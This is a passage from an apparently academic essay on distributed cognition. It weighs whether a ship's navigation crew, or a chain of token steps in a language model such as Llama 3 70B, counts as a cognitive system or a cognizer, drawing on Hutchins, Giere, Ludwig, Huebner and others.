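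Hutchins could reply that hardly any of the view matters to the fix, because the bearing taker needs only one angle from it, and the telephone carries that angle. But if we count only what the task needs, the bearing taker's link to the view is as narrow as the telephone link, and the crew still has no steep gradient around it. Blomberg adds that even if a ship did interact sparsely with the sea, this would probably be peculiar to ships and would do little to justify studying socio-technical systems in general as cognitive systems.

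The criterion works better for smaller and briefer units. As Blomberg explains, Hutchins's functional system includes the hairline and the degree scale while the bearing taker lines up the sight, then changes as the task moves on. Treating the whole crew as one system needs a different justification. Hollan and colleagues' emphasis on how the parts work together provides one, because the plotter can't do the job without the telephone, even though it carries very little information.

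The crew easily passes Giere's test, because a wrong bearing makes the fix wrong. It may also pass Clark's, since Blomberg allows that the work on the bridge may have developed so that each process depends heavily on the others. Rupert's procedure hardly applies, because it needs a subject with a fairly wide range of intelligent behaviour, and a navigation team, as a team, does only one job.

### Channel sizes in Llama 3 70B

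Meta published the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, so one choice carries at most

$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

or slightly more than two bytes. The model has 80 layers. Groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so each layer stores only 8 keys and 8 values per token, each with 128 numbers. At the usual two bytes per number, the cached states of one token take up

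$$80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

which is roughly 150,000 times as much as the token itself. (For a 128,000-token document this comes to 42 gigabytes. Eyuboglu and colleagues' figure of 84 gigabytes would fit four bytes per number.)

At each step, the model reads the cached states of all earlier tokens. It also passes data between its layers. Each layer receives a vector of 8,192 numbers from the layer below, which comes to about 1.3 million bytes over 80 layers. The cached states of just four earlier tokens take up the same amount. After 1,000 tokens, the model reads 328 million bytes of cached states per step, 250 times as much as its layers pass to one another.

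Measured in bytes, bandwidth stays high from one token step to the next but drops steeply between the run and its user, because the question and answer are sent as tokens of at most 17 bits each. A run therefore meets the bandwidth criterion much better than a crew does. But this result depends entirely on counting the cache as communication between steps. If only the chosen tokens count, the link between steps is as narrow as the link between the run and its user, and each step looks like a separate component.

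### Stored bytes and new information

The size of the cache says little about how much information it holds, because in an ordinary run the text and the weights determine its contents. In the notation of information theory, where H(X | Y) is the information in X that remains unknown to somebody who knows Y,

$$H(\text{cache} \mid \text{text, weights}) = 0$$

A 1,000-token text holds at most 17,000 bits of information, or about 2,100 bytes. For someone who knows the weights, the text's 328 million bytes of cache can't contain any more information than that.

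A token adds at most 17 bits, and only if all the choices are equally likely. A token that the model gives probability p adds −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9. If the system always picks the most probable token, the question and the weights determine the whole run, and new tokens add no information. If the system picks at random, the new information comes from the random-number generator, which is not part of the network.

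Measured this way, steps hardly interact through either channel under the bandwidth criterion. That would be a poor account of how a model reaches an answer, because the model still has to compute the answer even if the question and the weights determine it in advance. For a model with 70 billion weights, rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, or about two per weight for each token. The stored states save later steps this work, even though they add no new information in the technical sense.

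A better measure would be how much the later steps change when someone alters a channel's contents. The experiments on rhymes and summaries measured this for cached states. Experiments that replace a sentence of the reasoning measure it for tokens together with everything that follows from them. This measure suits Hutchins's framework because it concerns what later processes do with a representational state. But nobody seems to have measured both channels in one model on a common scale.

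### Hard cases

Under Rupert's test, unlike the others, the cognitive system is the model together with its loop and its memory, and a run is something that this system does. The weights and the machinery that stores and reads keys and values contribute to everything the model does, from arithmetic to verse. The text and cached states of a particular run contribute to one answer, and the system usually discards them afterward.

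Where we should draw the boundary of the cognitive system depends on what we want to explain. The model is the right unit for explaining why it is generally good at arithmetic. To explain why it wrote 15 and not 20 on a particular occasion, we also need the text and cached states of that run.

The table applies the tests to five cases, with bandwidth measured in bytes.

| Case | Bandwidth | Giere | Clark | Rupert |
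|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes the cache and rebuilds it from the text | Two systems with a narrow link | One system | One system | The same model throughout |
| Another model takes over halfway | Two systems | One system | Probably two | Two models |
| Two copies share the text but not the cache | Two systems | One system | Unclear | Two copies of one model |
| Steps pass on vectors instead of tokens | One system | One system | One system | One model |
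| An unrelated request runs on the same chip | Separate | Separate, unless it affects the answer | Separate | The request is not part of the model |

Until the cache is rebuilt, only the text connects the earlier steps to the later ones, and the text is 2,100 bytes where the cache was 328 million. Yet the rebuilt states are the same apart from tiny rounding differences, and the run normally continues as it would have done. If we locate boundaries by counting bytes, we have to place one here, even though the reasoning has not changed.

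By contrast, Kontonis and colleagues' model became less accurate when they rebuilt its cache without the deleted reasoning. Giere's test handles both cases, because losing those states affected the answers only in the second. Clark's test fits too, since the model had learned to rely on the missing states. Clark describes a similar setback in a monkey that had learned to move a cursor with brain signals. When researchers added a robot arm to the loop, which delayed the cursor by 60 to 90 milliseconds, the monkey performed much worse and needed two days of practice to recover.

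A model that takes over from another partway through an answer generally can't use the first model's cached states, because those vectors suit the weights that produced them, so it has to start from the text. Someone can therefore disconnect one model and connect another at the text, which is how Clark recognises separate components. But Giere's test includes both models in the system, because both shape the answer. The same ambiguity arises on a ship when a new watch takes over the old log and chart, and different people continue the navigation.

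Some systems use two models throughout. In speculative decoding, which Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues described in 2022, a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model always picks its most probable token, the small model makes the text arrive sooner without changing it. Although the small model helps with the whole answer, by Giere's test it has the same status as the coal mine.

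Suppose two machines with the same weights take turns adding a token, and each computes its own cache from the shared text. Only tokens pass between them, but apart from rounding differences, they produce the same text that either would have produced alone. The boundary between the machines could help an engineer explain a delay or a lost connection, but it doesn't help explain the content of the answer.

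Operators spread a language model over several chips when its weights do not fit on one. Llama 3 70B's weights, for example, take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than many AI chips can hold. By Hollan and colleagues' standard, being separate objects does not make the chips separate cognitive systems.

In latent reasoning, a model does some of its intermediate work without writing it out as text. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model to feed its top layer's vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. In a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions, that vector would have room for about 131,000 bits, compared with 17 for a token.

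Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason with vectors instead of written tokens. On a logic test that required a lot of searching, the model got 97.0 percent right, compared with 77.5 percent when it wrote out a chain of thought. On grade-school math problems, it got only 34.1 percent right, compared with 42.9 percent with a written chain of thought. The researchers think a vector can keep several possible next steps open at once, which a single token can't do.

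However, a model may not use the full width of a wide channel. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examined a related method, which feeds back a blend of several candidate tokens, and found that later steps mostly followed the strongest candidate. Still, latent reasoning makes a run harder to divide, because there is no new text between two vectors for a different model to continue from, and that model probably couldn't use the vector.

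Operators usually process many people's requests together so that the chip can read the weights from memory once for all of them. Two strangers' questions may go through the same chip at the same moment, but neither run attends to the other's tokens, so it seems obvious that the two runs should count as separate cognitive systems.

The number of requests a chip is processing can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the sums. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the system always picking the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They traced the differences to the varying load on the server. When they used software that prevents load from affecting the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same.

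A stranger's request can therefore change the wording of somebody else's answer. Giere is inclined to count everything that actually affects the specific quality of the output as part of the system, which would include the stranger's request. He could exclude it only by limiting the system to things that somebody designed to affect the output. He thought this detail was not worth arguing over, but here it determines whether the request is part of the system.

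## Does a system that cognises have to be a cognizer?

Four premises lead from Hutchins's account of a ship's crew to the conclusion that the crew is a subject in its own right:

1. Fixing a ship's position is a cognitive task.
2. The crew and its instruments do this task together, and no member does it.
3. Whatever does a cognitive task cognises.
4. Whatever cognises is a cognizer.

If all four premises are true, the crew and its instruments together are a cognizer. No single author appears to state the argument in this form, but it makes the authors easy to compare, because those who reject the conclusion object to different steps. Since the argument is valid, they have to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning within the argument.

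Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, because a navigator who fixes a ship's position alone certainly has to think. But a satellite receiver also fixes one, and few people would say that it cognises. If "cognitive task" only means a task for which a person needs cognition, premise 1 holds, but premise 3 needs a separate argument.

### What Hutchins claims for the crew

Blomberg finds four separate claims in Hutchins's work:

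- Ethnography: cognitive science has a poor idea of what minds are for, and studies of people at work can improve it.
- Computation: socio-technical systems compute, and cognitive science should study them as units.
- Extension: a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the body.
- Agency: a socio-technical system can have a form of agency, with memory, perception and reasoning of its own.

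One can accept some of these claims without the others. Someone might agree that a crew computes and still hold that every cognitive process happens inside a skull. Someone else might count a notebook as part of its owner's memory without thinking that any crew is an agent. The four-premise argument is for the agency claim, so its premises can't presuppose it.

Blomberg doubts that cognitive science has a reason to study whole crews unless the agency claim is true. One weaker reason is that people's thinking depends heavily on their surroundings. Sociologists who studied a London Underground control room found that its two staff constantly monitored each other, and each acted in ways that let the other see what was going on. Cognitive science should explain how a person manages this, but such an explanation would treat the control room as the setting for two people's cognition and would not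 require the room itself to cognise.

Hutchins goes much further in *Cognition in the Wild*, where, according to Blomberg, he ascribes perception, memory, error detection, self-reflection and confirmation bias to the navigation team. He means this literally. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes his reply to colleagues who asked about it: "It's not a metaphorical extension at all." Hutchins argues that engineers modelled the computer on organised groups of people and psychologists then modelled the individual mind on the computer, so the language of symbol processing applied to organisations before anyone applied it to minds.

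The history may well justify saying that a crew stores and processes symbols. It gives less support for saying that a crew perceives or remembers, because people used those words about one another long before there were computers.

### A bias that depends on who talks to whom

Confirmation bias is the tendency to keep a first interpretation and discount evidence against it. Hutchins had better evidence for this item on his list than for most of the others, because he could vary a group's organisation in a simulation and see how the bias changed.

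Each simulated person was a small neural network whose units stood for hypotheses about a situation. Consistent hypotheses strengthened one another and conflicting ones weakened one another, so a network tended to settle on one coherent interpretation and then keep it despite contrary evidence. An isolated network's interpretation depended on the connections among its hypotheses, the evidence available to it, and the hypotheses active at the start.

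Hutchins then let the networks communicate, so that the activity of a unit in one network affected the matching unit in another. When the networks communicated strongly from the start, they settled on the same interpretation, and the group could be more biased than its members were alone. When differing networks worked separately first, they produced a range of interpretations. The group then needs a way to choose one, such as a vote or a senior member's decision.

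A much simpler model than Hutchins's shows how communication can have this effect. Suppose n people all hold interpretation A. Each will give it up when the evidence for B, E, outweighs attachment to the existing view, w, plus an amount c for every other person who still holds A:

$$E > w + c\,(n-1)$$

Suppose there are five people and w is 1. If they don't communicate, c is 0, and any evidence stronger than 1 changes everybody's mind. If c is 0.5, the evidence has to be stronger than 3, which is three times as strong, even though nobody has become more attached to their own view.

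Keeping people apart can also make a group more accurate than its members. If five people are each right 70 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time. If four of them copy whoever speaks first, that falls to 70 percent.

So two groups of identical people can perform quite differently. This matters for team design, but it only partly supports premise 2. We can calculate the group's bias from a description of the people and their links, without attributing beliefs to the group. Also, slowness to respond to evidence is something that happens in a group, whereas fixing the ship's position is the crew's job.

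### Lawns, colours and radios

In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) defend group cognition without first defining cognition. They argue that groups have particular abilities that psychologists already study in individuals, mainly problem solving and memory. They rely on what they call the social parity principle, under which a group performs a cognitive process when it handles a task by a process that we would call cognitive if it took place in a head.

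Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, goes through their four main examples. One is the network of paths that people wear into the grass between university buildings. Walkers want a short route but also prefer ground that others have already flattened. In a simulation where paths were clearly visible but faded quickly when unused, the walkers produced a network close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings.

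For four buildings at the corners of a square with 100-metre sides, a separate straight path between every pair would take 683 metres. Two crossing diagonals take 283 metres. The shortest possible network has two junctions near the middle and takes

$$100\,(1+\sqrt{3}) \approx 273 \text{ metres}$$

Finding such networks for many points is a famously hard problem, and none of the walkers is trying to solve it.

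In another example, people in a network each choose a colour and try to differ from their neighbours. They usually succeed, and they can succeed faster when each person sees only their neighbours' colours, not everyone's. So giving each member more information does not always help the group.

The third is a guessing game played by 106 people in 18 groups. A computer picked a number between 51 and 100, each player entered a number from 0 to 50, and the group tried to make its numbers add up to the target. Suppose the target is 60 and five players enter 10 each, for a total of 50. If they are told they are 10 too low and each adds 10, the new total is 100, but if only one of them does, they hit the target. Over repeated games, some players came to react strongly to feedback while others barely changed their numbers, and the groups improved.

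The last example is transactive memory, in which members of a group remember different things and also remember who knows what. A team may be able to assemble a radio even though no member knows all the steps. People who trained together do better at this than people who learned the same skills separately.

Theiner and colleagues argue that in all the examples, the group's abilities depend on its organisation and are not simply the sum of the members' abilities. They also try to shift the burden of proof to anyone who rules out group cognition in advance. Such a "demergentist", they argue, must explain why cognitive properties should occur at only one level of organisation. Goldstone and Theiner (2017) later add, in *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, that clever individuals do not make group cognition redundant, because they can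 be the interacting parts of clever groups.

### Four people and a piano

The demergentist charge doesn't apply to Ludwig, who grants that a group of thinkers could in principle be a thinker itself. He objects that these examples don't show that any actual group is one.

He starts with sentences about groups. Suppose four people lift a piano. The sentence "they lifted a piano" might seem to have the form on the left, where e is the event and G the group. Ludwig argues that it has the form on the right:

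$$\exists e\,[\text{agent}(e, G) \wedge \text{lifting}(e)] \qquad \exists e\,[\forall x \in G\;\, \text{agent}(e, x) \wedge \text{lifting}(e)]$$

In the left-hand version, the group is the agent of the lifting. In the right-hand version, the piano going up was a single event, and every member was an agent of it. We don't need a fifth agent to explain how four people lifted a piano. "They solved the crossword" works the same way, even if each person could solve only a quarter of the clues.

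This affects premise 2. "The crew fixed the position" is true, and it may also be true that no sailor could have done so alone in the time, but on Ludwig's analysis both facts follow from several people having contributed to one result. Premise 3 then implies that those who did the task cognise, which nobody doubts, because they are sailors. To establish that there is a cognizer besides the sailors, premise 2 has to mean that the crew is itself an agent that fixed the position, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

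The social parity principle doesn't close the gap on either of the two readings Ludwig identifies. On the first, two processes are the same if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so a group and a person who both colour the network correctly are doing the same thing. This reading makes the principle false, because whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its results. On the second, the inner workings must match as well. People negotiating colours with their neighbours are not doing what one person does on seeing that two alternating colours will work around a ring with an even number of places. Even if something like that negotiation did go on inside a head, we would still have to ask whether it was cognitive.

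The lawn is a different kind of case. Ludwig denies that the walkers solve any problem, since none of them set out to. On his view, if university planners adjusted the grass so that short networks of paths would form, the planners solved the problem. If nobody did, the good result was a lucky accident, like finding treasure on a walk and paying off the mortgage with it.

He also imagines three people who work on one problem in succession, each for a lifetime, and together solve it, though none could have done so alone. He thinks it obvious that no group-level process took place, since the three never existed at the same time. This example will not persuade anyone who accepts Hollan and colleagues' idea that cognition can spread through time.

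### Do the bearing takers share the problem?

Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, think Ludwig's reply fails for the ship. On his account, a group solves a problem when its members all intentionally contribute to the solution. But the crew fixes the ship's position even though a bearing taker need not know what problem the team is solving and, according to Peck and Chemero, the participants are typically not trying to solve a common one.

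Hutchins's evidence is too weak to support this objection. He shows that a bearing taker could do the job without understanding it, but not that bearing takers usually lack that understanding. They hear the rest of the navigation team's reports, and many of them will later become recorders and plotters. Seifert and Hutchins saw sailors take responsibility for one another's parts of the process, which is hard to explain if the sailors had no idea what the process was for. Most bearing takers probably intend to help fix the position, even if they could not draw the lines themselves.

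Suppose, though, that one bearing taker knows only to read the scale when told. Ludwig could treat that sailor as he treats the walkers on the lawn, and say that those who do understand the problem solved it partly by arranging for somebody to read a scale. Premise 2 is then false in another way, since the navigator, or the navigator and the plotter, did the task with help. This seems acceptable for one ignorant sailor, but strained if everybody on the bridge is ignorant and the only people who understood the procedure designed it decades earlier. It would be odd to say either that those designers fixed this ship's position this morning or that nobody did. No real navigation team seems to be like this, however, so Peck and Chemero have found a possible gap in Ludwig's account more than a counterexample.

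Their larger disagreement with Ludwig is about what agency is. Drawing on the biologist Michael Levin, they argue that all intelligence may be collective, because even one human body depends on cells that coordinate to solve problems. They also deny that cognition requires mental representations. They would therefore compare the group with a whole organism rather than with what goes on in a head. On their view, if we would call a process cognitive in one organism, we should also call it cognitive in a group.

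The revised principle still leaves open Ludwig's question of what counts as the same process. Peck and Chemero accept that the principle may make every biological system an agent to some degree, which they consider a possible advantage. If they are right, the crew can be an agent, but so can a gut full of bacteria, which makes the conclusion of the four-premise argument much less interesting.

### Computing without cognising

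Premise 3 fails if a system can perform a cognitive task without cognising. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa take this view of the crew. According to Blomberg, they regard Hutchins's theory as an account of "naturally occurring computation", and think that the processes with the true mark of the cognitive occur only in brains, though this could have been otherwise.

The first part of their proposed mark is that cognitive processes work on representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A pencil line means a bearing only because navigators have agreed to read it as one, whereas my thought that the lighthouse is to the east means what it does without anyone interpreting it. Philosophers call the thought's meaning original and the line's meaning derived. The second part is that cognition involves particular kinds of processing. Human memory has quirks, such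 as better recall for the first and last items on a list, that a written log lacks.

The second part seems too strict as a general test, because a creature could remember things without sharing the quirks of human memory. But counting everything that contributes to intelligent behaviour as cognitive is too generous. Ludwig repeats Adams and Aizawa's point that many chemical reactions in the brain are necessary for intelligent behaviour, and we would learn nothing by calling them all cognitive.

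In Blomberg's summary, Rupert argues that a defender of group cognition must at least show that the group's representations are mental, and not just conventional signs that prompt mental representations in the members. He then goes through several leading theories of what makes a representation mental and concludes that the signs that group members pass around don't satisfy them. The line on the chart causes the plotter to think that the ship is at a certain place. For Rupert, the plotter's thought is the mental representation, and adding a second one that belongs to the crew explains nothing more.

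Hutchins's broad definition of computation does not distinguish mental representations from conventional ones. This is useful for tracing a bearing from the alidade to the chart, but it means that the tracing can't show whether Rupert is right.

### Huebner's limits on collective minds

The philosopher Bryce Huebner defends premise 3 for some groups while ruling out many others. Blomberg, in *Macrocognition*, a review of Huebner's book of the same name, lists three limits. We should not ascribe mental states to a collective when:

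- it is organised to carry out the goals of a few powerful or intelligent people;
- its behaviour bubbles up from individuals who follow simple rules;
- its members have the same kind of capacity as the one we want to ascribe to it, and its computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.

The second limit excludes traffic jams, and presumably the paths across the lawn. The third excludes some groups that other philosophers consider the clearest cases of group agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for instance, discuss three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

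| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant break it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

The majority opinions are inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from the results. It will then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit treat a group that reasons like this as an agent whose judgments can differ from those of its members. Huebner does not treat it as an agent, because each judge can already weigh two questions and draw a conclusion, as the court does.

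Huebner thinks the navigation team qualifies as a cognizer because we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rationally pursuing goals, and because its specialised subsystems jointly produce that behaviour. He thinks this is also the best current account of how individual minds work, so requiring more of a team would be arbitrary.

Whether the team passes is debatable. The captain sets its goals, which brings the team close to the first limit, though the captain's intelligence does not account for all of the team's. The third limit is a bigger problem, because one person does the navigation alone for most of a voyage, so a single member can do the kind of computation the team does. Huebner can answer that the limit concerns what the members are doing at the time, and that nobody on the bridge is doing the computation alone during a harbour approach. But the judges' case suggests that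 members' capacities matter too, and the plotter could fix a position alone, given more time.

Huebner also answers Rupert's demand by denying that a chart derives its meaning from people's interpretations that have a meaning of their own. What a navigator takes the lines to mean depends partly on brain activity that as such means nothing to the navigator, and partly on shared standards for drawing and reading charts. So the meaning of the navigator's interpretation is derived too.

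Huebner often defends collective mental states by comparing groups with individual people. When critics say that we don't need collective mental states because we can explain a group's behaviour by its members and their interactions, he replies that we could also explain a person's behaviour by brain systems and their interactions, and so do without the person's mental states. This reply works against anyone who thinks that explaining a thing by its parts makes the thing redundant, but it works less well against Ludwig, who objects that nobody has yet given evidence for the group's mental states. We had plenty of evidence for people's mental states before anybody could explain them in terms of neurons.

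### Representations that no member reads

Blomberg suggests a different way to meet Rupert's demand. Psychologists distinguish a person's beliefs from the information processing inside the person that makes those beliefs possible. One could make a similar distinction for a crew. The lines on the chart represent the ship's position to the plotter, but they also have a function in the team's workings that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. Blomberg calls representations in this second role "subsystemic", and tentatively proposes that a team might count as a kind of agent if it computed with subsystemic representations that did not represent anything to any of its members.

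If a team represented something that none of its members did, its behaviour would be much harder to explain through their thoughts. The navigation studies offer no clear example, because a team member reads each bearing and each line. The best candidate comes from the day the gyrocompass failed, when the sailors were dividing up the additions efficiently before any of them could have described the arrangement. In a sense, the arrangement carried information about which sums stayed constant from one bearing to the next. But no later process used it as a representation of that fact, so it looks like good organisation rather than something the team represented.

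The paths on the lawn may come closer. The wear on a path carries information about how many people have used it, and each walker responds to it only as easier ground. On its own, Blomberg's suggestion might make the walkers an agent, which is a poor result. Ludwig would say that the wear does not represent anything. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same way, but they can't misrepresent it, and he thinks representation requires the possibility of error. A line on a chart can be wrong, but whether it is wrong depends on what navigators mean by it.

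In the review of Huebner's book, Blomberg is more willing to accept that the crew is a cognitive system, but attaches less importance to it. Blomberg thinks Huebner has shown at most that the crew is a cognitive system in the sense that a honeybee colony or a face-recognising part of the brain is one. The plotted lines represent the ship's position for the team, as a bee's dance represents the distance to flowers for the colony. But they don't represent it to the team in the way they do to the plotter, who knows what would make them wrong.

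To be a cognizer, the team would itself have to be sensitive to the standards that give the plotted lines their meaning. Blomberg thinks the evidence would lie in how the team deals with other agents rather than in how it processes information internally. One test could be whether the team, as a team, answers for a bad position fix when the captain challenges it. If only the plotter apologises, that is evidence about the plotter rather than the team.

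This gives a reason to doubt premise 4. If cognising is what bee colonies and face-recognition areas do, a crew may well cognise, but very little follows about whether it is a subject with acts of its own. Conversely, Blomberg allows that a corporation might be a person that can take responsibility for what it does, even if its internal workings are nothing like those of a cognitive system.

### Giere's knowledge without a group knower

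Giere accepts that crews and laboratories cognise but denies that they are cognizers. He traces the opposite view to an assumption that cognition must belong to a mind, which he considers unnecessary. He thinks "mind" can remain an everyday word for something that people and perhaps some animals have, while "cognition" is a technical term that scientists may develop as they find useful. He thinks the question of whether there are extended minds has no definite answer yet, and that the answer will depend on many small decisions about how best to build a science.

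He works this out in an argument with Knorr-Cetina about large physics experiments. She observed that no person or small group could produce the results of such an experiment, and that physicists name the experiment as the source rather than any individual. She concluded that the experiment had replaced the individual scientist as the "epistemic subject", the one who knows. She also compared the constant talk within an experiment to a sort of consciousness.

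Giere thinks that she was right about the cognition but wrong to look for a new knower. She assumed that if an experiment produces knowledge, something must be the knower, and since no individual could fill that role, it had to be the experiment. He proposes that we say "these experiments indicate that p" and leave out the knower. Individuals can't produce the result by themselves, but they can come to know it in the ordinary way, by learning what the experiment found.

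Giere's *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition* considers three answers to the question of where the knowledge is: in the whole system as a super-agent, in the people only, or in no particular knower. He argues for the second by comparing instruments with a falling ball, which obeys a law relating its height to the time but doesn't know where it is. He favours combining this with the third answer. A result counts as scientific knowledge only once it is public, so for a short time the members of a team may each know something that is not yet scientific knowledge. On that view, the system that produces scientific knowledge is the whole scientific community, including its journals.

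The impersonal wording suits published science better than ship navigation, where a position fix is useful for about three minutes and nobody publishes it. When we ask who knows where the ship is, we want to know who could tell the captain. Giere can name the navigator, who in his account knows the result before anybody else does.

Vaesen takes another example from Giere's later work. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers much faster than the person could alone, and the two do the calculation together. But it would be strange to say that the pair forgot the answer, and stranger to say that they regretted forgetting it. The word "cognitive" seems to apply to the pair in a way that "forgets" and "regrets" do not.

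*Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003) describes the Hubble Space Telescope and the people who run it as a hybrid system of physical, computational and human parts, in which the only agency is ordinary human agency.

### Vaesen's objection and Giere's answer

Vaesen thinks that this position collapses into the traditional one that Giere wanted to replace. Suppose the Hubble system exists to produce knowledge, which we can call Φ. It does so in four steps: the telescope captures data (φ₁), sends them to Earth (φ₂), and computers put them into a form that people can use (φ₃). Somebody then turns the data into knowledge (φ₄):

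$$\Phi:\quad \varphi_1 \rightarrow \varphi_2 \rightarrow \varphi_3 \rightarrow \varphi_4$$

In a genuine system, no part does by itself what the whole does. No single part of a watch keeps time, for example. But Giere says that only people can know things, so a person must carry out φ₄. Vaesen thinks this makes producing knowledge the job of one part, so that Φ and φ₄ are the same. This leaves the old picture of individual cognition, in which a machine supplies data and a scientist produces knowledge from them, and each could do its job without the other.

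The claim that Φ and φ₄ are the same seems wrong, because they take different inputs. The scientist starts with images and the whole system starts with light from distant galaxies, though both arrive at knowledge. If sharing an output were enough to make two functions the same, a sailor who only read the finished position off the chart and told the captain would be doing everything the crew does.

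This doesn't affect Vaesen's second argument, which is that keeping the traditional picture is justified as long as the two-system description explains everything the one-system description does. Calling intergalactic data transmission "cognitive" is a radical step, and anyone who takes it should be able to say what it helps us explain. The scientist's dependence on the telescope isn't enough to justify it, because we also depend on sunlight to see, and nobody counts the sun as part of our cognitive system. Vaesen doesn't deny that distributed cognition might one day prove useful in the study of science, but recommends waiting until detailed fieldwork shows that it explains more.

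Some fieldwork of this kind already exists for the ship. Hutchins explained errors and their correction by how information and experience move through the team. A description of a plotter who receives data from "the rest" would leave much of that out. One can still describe the same facts, as Ludwig would, as the work of several individual cognizers who depend on one another.

In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011), Giere rejects a principle on which Vaesen's criticism relies, that people and artefacts in a cognitive system must be on equal terms. He holds that only the human parts of the system have cognitive states such as knowledge, although the system that produces those states extends beyond the human parts. He also says that Vaesen has misread the principle.

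Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, also finds this answer inadequate, but from the opposite side, considering Giere too attached to the traditional idea of the mind. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, argue that some of the criticisms misinterpret Giere. They also discuss two recent attempts to say when mental properties can reasonably be extended to distributed systems.

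Giere wrote in 2002 that scientists could extend the concept of cognition to places where there are no minds, but in 2011 he described scientific cognition as centred on humans. The two statements are consistent if the first meant only that parts of a process, such as drawing lines on a chart, can be cognitive outside anybody's head. If it meant that a whole system could cognise with no person in it, he seems to have retreated from that view by 2011. Even in 2002, though, he noted that every cognitive system that then existed included a human.

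A system that cognises might have to contain a cognizer without being one. Vaesen mentions the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who accepts that cognitive processes can extend into the environment but requires every such process to belong to a subject. Rowlands introduced this condition so that what happens inside a pocket calculator would not count as cognition. On the ship, a sailor who uses the chart could meet the condition, and the crew would not have to be a subject as well. To conclude that the crew is also a cognizer, someone would have to show that the whole process of fixing the ship's position belongs to one subject and that no individual sailor could be that subject.

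### Whether there is a centre

If a distributed system always had one person at its centre, that person would be the natural owner of its cognition. Clark holds a view close to this and, as Blomberg notes, calls it "organism-centered". In his account, tools and other people can become part of a cognitive system, but the system forms around a biological individual, whose brain does most to bring the parts together and keep them working.

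Hutchins objected in 2011 that this gives the individual brain too much credit. People learn cultural practices, such as how to plot a fix on a chart and whom to report it to, rather than inventing them on the spot, and these practices do much to bring people and tools together into a working system. By 2013, he was proposing to shift attention from local examples of extended minds to the whole "cultural-cognitive ecosystem" in which people think. On his account, some systems have one centre, some have several and some have none, so we have to find out which is true of a given system.

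Clark could accept that culture matters and still insist that it works through organisms, since a practice nobody had learned would not bring anything together. But this shows only that the crew needs organisms, not that one of them is its centre.

Whether the bridge team has a centre depends on the kind of centre. Information converges on the plotting table, so the plotter is at the centre of the information flow. Authority comes from the captain and the navigator, but neither of them gave the team its new division of labour when the gyrocompass failed. One person navigating alone in open water fits Clark's description much better.

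If the crew has no centre, its cognition can't belong to a central sailor. The remaining possibilities are that it belongs to the crew as a whole, to several sailors jointly, or to nothing. Hutchins's evidence that the crew lacks a centre is compatible with all three. Brown distinguishes a cautious reading of distributed cognition, in which agency stays with individuals, from the more radical one that Hutchins's own statements support. A crew without a centre is compatible with both readings.

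### Who rejects which premise

Nobody in this debate rests the case on premise 1. The others divide the authors as follows.

| Author | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchins | None | The crew literally remembers, perceives and has biases |
| Theiner and colleagues | None, for problem solving and memory | Group abilities depend on organisation and exceed the sum of the members' abilities |
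| Peck and Chemero | None | Coordinated behaviour may be enough for a minimal kind of agency |
| Ludwig | 2, if it makes the crew a single agent | Several sailors are agents of one result |
| Vaesen | 2, if only people can know things | One person turns the data into knowledge |
| Adams and Aizawa | 3 | The crew computes, but cognition as we know it occurs in brains |
| Rupert | 3 | The crew's signs are conventional, not mental |
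| Huebner | 3 as a general rule, though not for the navigation team | A group needs the right internal organisation, and many groups lack it |
| Giere | 4 | Cognition can be distributed while knowledge and agency remain with people |

Blomberg is hard to place in the table. In the 2009 paper, Blomberg says the case for studying crews in cognitive science depends on their being agents, but leaves open whether they are. This ties cognising closely to being a cognizer. In the 2014 review, Blomberg loosens the tie by accepting that a crew may be a cognitive system of the same modest sort as a bee colony, but asks why this should matter if the crew is neither conscious nor responsible for what it does.

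## Who or what reasons in a chain of token steps

The plotter, the recorder and the two bearing takers in a ship's crew each think, whether or not the crew as a whole does. A forward pass may not think at all, so if a run of token steps does not think as a whole, there may be no thinker in it.

The two most appealing ways of denying that the crew is a cognizer rely on the people in it. Ludwig says that several agents produced one result, as when four people lift a piano. To say the same of a run, we would have to put token steps in the sailors' places:

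$$\exists e\,[\forall x \in R\;\, \text{agent}(e, x) \wedge \text{answering}(e)]$$

Here R is the set of token steps in the run, and the formula is true only if every step is an agent of the answering. On Ludwig's account, that means every step contributes intentionally. Nobody has shown that a forward pass intends anything, and it would be odd to say that the step that adds a comma intends to help convert yards into knots.

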